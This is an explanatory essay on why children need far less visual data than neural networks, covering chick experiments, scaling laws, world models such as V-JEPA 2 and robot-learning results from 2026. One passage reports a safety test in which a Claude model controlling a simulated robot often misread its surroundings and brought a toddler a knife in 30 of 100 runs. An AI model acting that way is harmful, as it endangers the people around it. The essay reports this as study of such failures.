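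Chicks don't learn everything efficiently. Wood and Wood (2024), in *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, raised 12 chicks with a line drawing in place of a shaded object. After more than 100 hours of viewing, the group performed at chance, and only four chicks did better. *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains* (2024) compared networks with these chicks and found that transformers matched their successes and failures, while convolutional networks did not. Convolutional networks have more built-in structure than transformers, so adding structure can evidently make a network less like a chick.

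Chicks don't seem to have a much better learning method than networks for recognising one object from new angles. They appear to learn from almost nothing only if we count the objects they see instead of the views. But telling one object from another is far easier than recognising any cup as a cup, and chicks and networks could still differ on harder tasks.

### What evolution can pass on

In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that much of what animals do isn't learned. A colt can walk within hours of birth, too soon to have learned by trial and error. On this view, training a network from random weights should be compared with evolution and childhood combined, not with childhood alone.

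Zador also pointed out that the genome is too small to contain a wiring diagram of the brain. It has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a full list of the brain's 150 trillion synapses (connections between neurons) would need nearly a million times as much space as the genome has. Genes must instead provide compact rules, such as "connect to your neighbours in this layer".

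Convolution is a compact rule of this kind, and the table shows how much it can achieve. The 34-layer network scored 76.1% with random weights, before learning anything from the chamber, although the probe on top of it used labels.

An essay published on the forum LessWrong in June 2026 argues that "evolution" is an incomplete answer. Evolution had its own data, hundreds of millions of years of lives and deaths, and an explanation has to specify what the child inherits from it. The genome is too small to hold a catalogue of objects, and cups are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone to recognise them.

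Children may inherit a way of generating practice data, such as retinal waves. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) found in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* that training on simulated waves gave transformers some of the organisation of a newborn's visual system. Artificial data can help language models similarly. The LessWrong essay describes an experiment in which Lee and colleagues first trained a model on grids of cells that changed according to random rules. About 160 million tokens of these patterns prepared the model for language better than 1.6 billion tokens of web text did.

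Evolution might also have given children a better learning rule or better rewards. According to the essay, a better learning rule is doubtful, because the rules that neuroscientists have proposed for the brain generally work no better on computers than the standard method, but better rewards are more plausible. Programs with a built-in reward for novelty beat a standard human score on every game in a set of 57 Atari games, including some where ordinary rewards are so rare that other programs learned almost nothing. Novelty rewards could help a child choose what to look at, but they don't explain how she learns from what she sees.

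### Would a bigger network need less data?

A larger network generally needs less data to reach the same level of performance. For language models, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) described this with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the model's average error in predicting text, N is its number of weights and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The other letters are constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated in 2024:

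L ≈ 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

Making N larger shrinks the second term, so the third can grow without raising the total, which means that D can be smaller.

The LessWrong essay argues that the brain's size helps to explain why people need so little data. It compares the brain's 150 trillion synapses with a rumoured 10 trillion weights in Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's largest models. It argues that evolution could add synapses but not years of experience, so it produced a huge network that learns from little data.

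The formula gives this argument only limited support. With 10 trillion weights and 40 trillion tokens, the second term is about 0.014 and the third about 0.022. Multiplying the weights by 15 cuts the second term to 0.006. The third can then rise to 0.031 without changing the total, which takes 16 trillion tokens, so the larger model needs 2.5 times less data. Even an infinitely large model would need 10 trillion tokens. By the essay's estimate, a 12-year-old has heard 100 million words, about 100,000 times fewer.

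These numbers come from extending the formula far beyond the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, and they apply only to text. Orhan's formula for video multiplies the terms instead of adding them, so increasing size could reduce the data needed more for vision than for text. But brain size can't fully explain children's visual learning either, because chicks, whose brains are much smaller than ours, learn to recognise objects.

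Synapses are also hard to equate with weights. In 2021, Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single brain cell, which suggests that a synapse might be worth many weights. Byrnes has argued that much of this complexity may be irrelevant to what the cell computes. Engineers use 22 numbers to describe the physics of a transistor, although in a computer it only switches on and off. The brain also has to build separate edge detectors for each part of the visual field, while a convolutional network uses the same weights everywhere.

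### Getting more from each experience

A learner may also need less data if it computes more. After seeing a cup fall once, a child could imagine it falling from a chair or a shelf, or plan what to try next.

EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, shows how well this can work. It learns a model of a game, uses the model to plan its moves and revisits old experience as it improves. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its median score was 1.29 times the human standard. It beat the standard on 15 games but did terribly on some that require long exploration, such as Private Eye, where it scored 100 and people score about 70,000.

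Byrnes doubts that imagined experience explains much about how people learn from so little. Someone who plays chess in her head isn't paying attention to the world, so imagined experience replaces real experience rather than adding to it. For the same reason, Byrnes thinks a fair comparison should count a program's imagined games as well as its real ones. A commenter suggested that unconscious simulations might run much faster than real time, which Byrnes found implausible. But the brain does replay past routes faster than it first experienced them, and much of this replay happens during sleep, when a child isn't missing any real experience. That weakens Byrnes's objection, but nobody knows how much children learn from replay.

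### Words, touch and pointing

Some of a child's experience comes from other people. Around her first birthday, she begins to look where an adult points. If the adult says "cup" while pointing at one, she gets something close to a labelled picture.

A few labels can replace a great deal of video. In Orhan's 2021 projections, doubling the number of labelled photographs cut the video needed more than a hundredfold. The exact factor depends on a long extrapolation, but it makes sense that labels would reduce the amount of video needed. Hearing the same word for a mug and a paper cup can teach a child that they belong together, which the child couldn't learn from watching a mug turn.

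In the BabyView recordings, what people said had almost no connection with what the camera showed. Moments when speech matches what the child sees may still be common enough to matter, especially if pointing helps the child notice them. But a network trained on the video and speech gets no separate signal that picks out those moments.

Touch lets a child check what she guesses from sight. When she holds a cup, for example, she can feel that the far side is round. Head-camera video doesn't record touch, so a network trained on it receives only part of the child's data, which makes the gap between them look larger than it is. Touch and speech can't explain the chicks' success, though, because no one named the object on the screen and the chicks couldn't feel its shape.

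### What people already know

Older children and adults learn quickly partly because they have already learned so much. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey and colleagues tested this with a simple game of platforms, ladders and monsters. They made versions that hid familiar cues, for example by replacing meaningful objects with plain blocks, adding distracting blocks or turning the game on its side.

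People finished the original game in under two minutes but took more than 20 when several cues were missing at once. Without those cues, they explored almost at random, and many resorted to memorising which moves worked. In a smaller version of the game, most of these changes had little effect on a program that learned by trial and error, because it had never relied on what ladders and monsters mean. The program slowed down, however, when things with the same function no longer looked alike.

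The players' speed therefore came largely from knowledge they brought to the game, but the experiment doesn't show how they got that knowledge. They must have learned that keys open doors, but their expectation that things fall could be partly innate. Prior learning also can't explain how a baby learns to see in her first months, when she has little earlier experience to draw on.

### Is the brain's learning algorithm better?

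The LessWrong essay concludes that most of the gap comes from causes like these. In its driving example, a teenager needs a few dozen hours of practice, while companies train self-driving cars on billions of miles. But the teenager has already spent nearly two decades seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do. The car's network also has to be small, because Tesla's on-board computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most about 32 billion weights. The essay predicts that known methods will close much of the remaining gap, though usually by using more computation.

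Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a person's 30 hours of driving practice with a self-driving car's billions of miles, but still thinks the brain has a much better learning algorithm. As a fairer comparison, Byrnes suggests giving a general learning program the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, and then 30 hours in a car. According to Byrnes, no existing program would learn to drive like a person this way, and if one could, somebody would have used it, because that would be far easier than what the car companies do.

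The essay grants that some ideas are missing, but gives about a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from around two years of varied driving. A network that size wouldn't fit in a car, which might be why nobody has built it. Byrnes accepts that the brain's size could in theory explain its efficiency, but thinks this is unlikely because the brain keeps learning throughout life and because of how its circuits are structured.

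Neither side has run the experiment, so they disagree partly about what to infer from its absence. Byrnes's argument is fairly strong for skills like driving, where a working system would be worth a lot of money. It is weaker for early vision, where the chick studies made a small-scale version of the comparison Byrnes asks for and existing algorithms did well.

### Which explanations compete with the stream?

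A true alternative to continuous video and active exploration would reduce the data a child needs by just as much even if all the child's experience came as unrelated pictures. Brain size and built-in wiring could meet this test, since large networks and convolutional networks both learn well from photographs. Hearing the names of objects could too, because a label works as well on a photograph as on a cup in the hand.

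Imagination and planning wouldn't work for a learner who had seen only unrelated pictures. To imagine a cup falling, a learner needs to know what tends to happen next, which those pictures don't show. Touch would be much less useful unless the learner felt and saw the same thing together. Pointing also depends on timing, since a child has to connect the finger, the word and the object. A learner's prior knowledge could have come from either continuous video or unrelated pictures, but the players in Dubey and colleagues' study mostly used knowledge of how things move and what they do.

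Even explanations that really compete with continuous video can also work alongside it. In the shape experiment, Pandey and colleagues also restricted how the virtual chick moved, for example by keeping its head still. The larger transformers then mostly failed to group objects by shape, while convolutional networks still succeeded. The convolutional networks' built-in structure made up for less varied views, but not for false information about which views belonged together.

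## How much does this matter for building AI systems?

Even if continuous video and active exploration fully explained why children need so little data, it would be worth building machines that learn this way only where that worked better or cost less than the alternatives. Researchers disagree about how often that would be.

### The case for learning like a child

Dupoux and colleagues argue that today's AI systems don't learn for themselves. Engineers collect and filter the data, design the training tasks and decide when to move on. Once a model is in use, it learns essentially nothing more. A child manages her own learning, and can learn about a new toy by trying it out, watching another child play with it or listening to an adult explain it.

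They propose a machine with one system that learns from observation, another that learns from action, and a controller that switches between them. Suppose a household robot built this way is learning to pour water from a jug. By watching people pour, its observation system learns to predict what happens when a jug tilts, which makes trial and error much easier. The robot can represent the scene with a few features, such as the jug's angle, instead of millions of pixels, and it can compare possible movements before trying them. Its prediction errors can also serve as a reward for exploring, although a robot that seeks only surprise may get stuck watching television static.

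In return, the action system provides better data. The robot can turn the jug to see its far side, or tilt it to an angle the robot hasn't yet learned to predict the result of. Even when the robot is only trying to fill a glass, its attempts produce relevant recordings, and its record of its own movements can partly replace human labels.

The controller monitors simple signals, such as uncertainty, prediction error and battery level, and uses them to route data between the two systems and a memory store. It doesn't process images or plan movements. If the robot keeps spilling, the controller might stop its attempts and have it watch a person instead. While the robot charges, the controller could disconnect the camera and motors and train both systems on stored experience, much as the brain seems to do during sleep.

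The machine is hard to get started because each part depends on the others. Dupoux and colleagues suggest using simulated evolution. A program would give many learners different initial settings, let each one learn for a simulated lifetime and keep the settings that work best. Each lifetime gives this search only one data point, so they expect it to take millions of lifetimes. The finished machine might learn from little data, but finding its initial settings would take an enormous amount. They call their design a tentative blueprint and think fully autonomous learning across a broad range of tasks is probably decades away.

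LeCun, who co-wrote the proposal, has also founded a company, AMI, to build world models. According to The Next Web, he left Meta to start it and raised a reported $1 billion in initial funding. He argues that language models can score every possible next word, but no system can predict every pixel of the next video frame, because some details are unpredictable, such as where each droplet will go when a bottle falls and splashes. AMI's models therefore predict features, as V-JEPA 2 does.

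LeCun cites the absence of household robots and of cars that can drive themselves everywhere as evidence that language models lack something important. He expects the first uses of world models to be industrial, such as controlling factories and engines. His case is mainly about learning by watching, so if AMI succeeds, that would be stronger evidence for the value of video than for the value of exploration.

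### What machines have achieved without a childhood

By late 2026, AI systems that had learned mostly from text and separate images had proved famous open conjectures, including the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science. The evaluation group METR reported in November that public models could complete some tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, succeeding about half the time. None of these systems had spent years looking at objects and handling them, so a great deal of intelligence evidently doesn't require a child's visual experience. These results also count against suggestions, cited by Dupoux and colleagues in March, that larger language models might be reaching diminishing returns.

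Text is more like shuffled video clips than shuffled photographs, because the words within each document stay in order. After learning to predict text, language models also learn by acting, as they attempt problems and receive rewards for good answers. Computers can check a proof or run a program with little computation, so models can practise on a huge scale. The success of language models is therefore strong evidence against the need for a child's visual stream, but not against the value of learning from one's own actions.

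Another argument against imitating children is that using less data saves little money where data is plentiful. For example, a method that needs half as many internet photographs but twice as much computation per photograph may save nothing.

Robots are different because someone usually has to produce their data. Typically, a person operates the robot remotely, performing a task hundreds of times, and engineers then train a model on the recordings, according to an interview in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Recording a million hours this way would take 500 people one year, if each worked 2,000 hours.

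### Can cheap video replace robot data?

*V-JEPA 2* tested whether passive video could reduce the need for robot recordings. The researchers trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video and a million photographs. They then froze it and trained a second network to predict how a scene would change when a robot arm moved. The second network was trained on less than 62 hours of recordings of people operating an arm, including both failures and successes, with no labels for the task or outcome.

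To make the robot move a cup, the researchers gave it photographs of the results it should achieve. A program then searched for the action a that minimised

E(a) = ‖P(a, s, z) − z*‖₁

where s is the gripper's current position, z is the set of features the first network extracts from the current camera image, and z* is the set of features for the goal photograph. P is the second network's prediction of the features after the action. The bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences, so the program looked for the action whose predicted result was most like the goal. The robot took that action, looked again and made a new plan.

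The researchers tried this in two laboratories absent from the training data, with ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. Using V-JEPA 2, the robot picked up a cup and moved it to a new place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, which had learned to copy movements from more than a million robot recordings, succeeded in 15% of attempts with the cup and 10% with the box. With only a photograph of the goal and none of the intermediate steps, V-JEPA 2 gripped the cup in 65% of attempts and the box in 25%.

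The robot took 16 seconds to plan each action, so moving a cup took nearly five minutes of planning. The researchers also had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked.

V-JEPA 2 used only about six days of a child's waking time in robot data, but it also trained on a million hours of video, as much as 60 children see by the age of four. The experiment supports the idea that cheap video can replace expensive robot data, but not that machines can learn from as little total experience as children do. It also doesn't show that video was better than photographs, because Octo used a different method to choose its movements. More video alone was not enough. Cosmos, a video-generating model trained on 20 million hours, failed every time it tried to move the cup or the box.

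### Robots in late 2026

Newer robots are much more capable. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced its latest model for turning camera images and instructions into movements (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). On Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot used it to move metal brackets from bins to the right containers, while a second model kept track of the steps. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, though a Chinese news article, 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), notes that Google didn't disclose the number of attempts.

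Results on other tasks varied. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), success rates rose from 0% with an earlier model to 93% for closing a toolbox and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. These scores don't show how efficiently the robot learned, because they don't include the amount of training data.

General language models have also become surprisingly good at controlling robots. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. It practised each task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts in scenes with new rooms, lighting and task details.

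Language models now rank first and second on an index of robot-control tests described in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. This is a serious problem for LeCun's view that language models don't understand the physical world. It is weaker evidence that machines can learn about the physical world from unrelated pictures, since the models' training data may include plenty of video.

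Language models may also depend on other software to move a robot. In July 2026, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that could already handle the movements. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a later comparison in which four leading models were better than specialised robot systems at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse than the best specialised system at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. Knowledge from text and pictures seems to help a robot decide what to do more than it helps it move, though this could change quickly. Playground reports that the top system's odds of success on precision tasks rose 21-fold in three months, after a year without measurable progress.

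Household robots still seem some way off. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, found no evidence that any robot had worked unattended for a sustained period across a broad range of tasks.

### Deciding where to look

A robot in a new place has to find things before it can use them. *Thinking in 360°* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of search with panoramic pictures of places such as stations, shops and museums. A model saw only a narrow part of the scene at a time and could turn its view to see more. It had to find either an object, such as a product on a shelf, or the direction to a destination, such as a station exit.

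The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 32% of the objects and 33% of the directions. Some models recognised a sign but didn't turn the way it pointed, or chose a route through a wall. Two methods that scored 88% at finding details in ordinary still pictures scored only 2.5% and 11.6% here, so searching a still picture is evidently a different skill from choosing where to turn.

But models could learn much of this from demonstrations. Yu and colleagues trained a small model on 2,000 recorded searches, which raised its score on objects from 15% to 41%. Further training by trial and error raised it to 47%. On directions, the recordings raised the score from 6% to 23%, and trial and error added only two more points. Training on someone else's choices therefore produced most of the improvement, although the trial-and-error training was short.

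These scores are more than a year old, so they don't show the limit of current models. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes a jump in spatial reasoning with GPT-6 Astra, which also painted the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. Given Astra's results at controlling robots, the best models probably search much better now too, but those tests measure a different skill.

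Continuous experience can help a robot while it acts, even if its model learned from shuffled data. In a small test reported by 新智元, Astra had to put a block in a box in four different layouts. It succeeded in all four with a record of what it had already done, but in only two without one. In both failures, it picked up the block but kept repeating the same unsuccessful attempt to put it down.

### What streams and exploration cost

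Video of a four-year-old's 16,000 waking hours would fill 16 terabytes at one gigabyte an hour, a plausible size for compressed video. That is nearly as much as LeCun's 2024 estimate of the text used to train a language model, 20 terabytes.

Learning from long clips also takes a lot of computation. *V-JEPA 2* estimates that training its largest network entirely on 16-second clips at high resolution would take a single graphics processor about 60 years. Using shorter, lower-resolution clips until the last stage of training cut this roughly eightfold. Lengthening the clips from 16 frames to 64 (16 seconds) raised average accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, and longer clips brought no further improvement. At least on those tests, there was little to gain from linking moments more than 16 seconds apart.

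A live stream also can't be sped up, which is a more basic disadvantage. Thousands of processors can work through stored recordings at once, but a robot that learns only from its own camera needs four years to get four years of experience. A company could pool data from a thousand robots, though the result would be much less like one child's experience. Methods such as StreamMAE make it easier to learn from a stream in order, but they don't make the stream arrive faster.

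Exploration in the real world is also slow. In Zarifis and colleagues' simulation, better curiosity saved 6 million steps. A real robot arm making one movement a second would need about 69 days to take that many, not counting repairs, so data efficiency could be worth a lot of money for physical robots.

Trial and error can also be dangerous. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved safely when the situations were described in text, but often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot. One model brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the tests to provoke failures, so these aren't real-world rates. But a robot that deliberately tries things whose results it can't predict needs particularly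 good safeguards.

Simulators avoid the danger and can run faster than real time. *Genie Sim 3.0* (2026) offers more than 10,000 hours of simulated robot data covering over 200 tasks, and reports that such data can effectively replace real recordings under controlled conditions. But a robot can learn only what the simulator reproduces. If simulated water doesn't behave like real water, for example, the robot won't learn much about spilling from a simulated jug.

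### Cheaper training, learning on the job and models of children

How much evidence an engineer needs depends on what the method is for. If the aim is to make initial training cheaper, a video method has to produce better results than the best available mixture of text, photographs and video at the same total cost. Outperforming a network trained on single frames of the same video is not enough, because developers can train a commercial model on other data too.

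*V-JEPA 2* suggests that a mixture of video and photographs is likely to work best. A quarter of the examples in its initial training were ImageNet photographs, which the researchers repeated to make motionless clips. Increasing the collection from 2 million to 22 million videos and photographs raised average accuracy by only 1.0 point. In a separate comparison, selecting scenes that resembled those in existing research datasets raised accuracy by 1.4 points over unselected video. Choosing good data may therefore help more than collecting more video, even if engineers, rather than the learner, do the choosing.

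Streams and exploration are better suited to learning after deployment. A robot in a new home receives its experience in order, has to act on it and can't wait for thousands of hours of recordings. A useful test would measure how much the robot improves after an hour or a day, whether it keeps its old skills and how much damage it does while learning. Google DeepMind (2026) says one of its models can adapt to an entirely new robot body with a few hours of data, so some of this adaptation is already fast.

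A robot may be able to learn without changing its weights. GPT-6.2 Astra kept what it had learned from practice in notes and code, which avoids correlated gradients and catastrophic forgetting. Notes may work less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as how tightly to grip a wet glass. Changing the weights also creates a safety problem, because a system that keeps learning can change after engineers have tested it. Dupoux and colleagues suggest that people should be able to audit the controller and intervene in what it does.

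Scientists who want to model child development care much less about high scores and low costs. They need a network that receives roughly what a child receives, learns skills in a similar order and makes similar mistakes. V-JEPA 2 learned from a million hours of video, so it isn't a realistic model of one child's learning, however useful it is for robots. ZWM, which learned from children's recordings but not from their actions, is a better candidate. Researchers could train one version of such a network with the head movements that BabyView recorded and another without them, then compare both with children of the same age.
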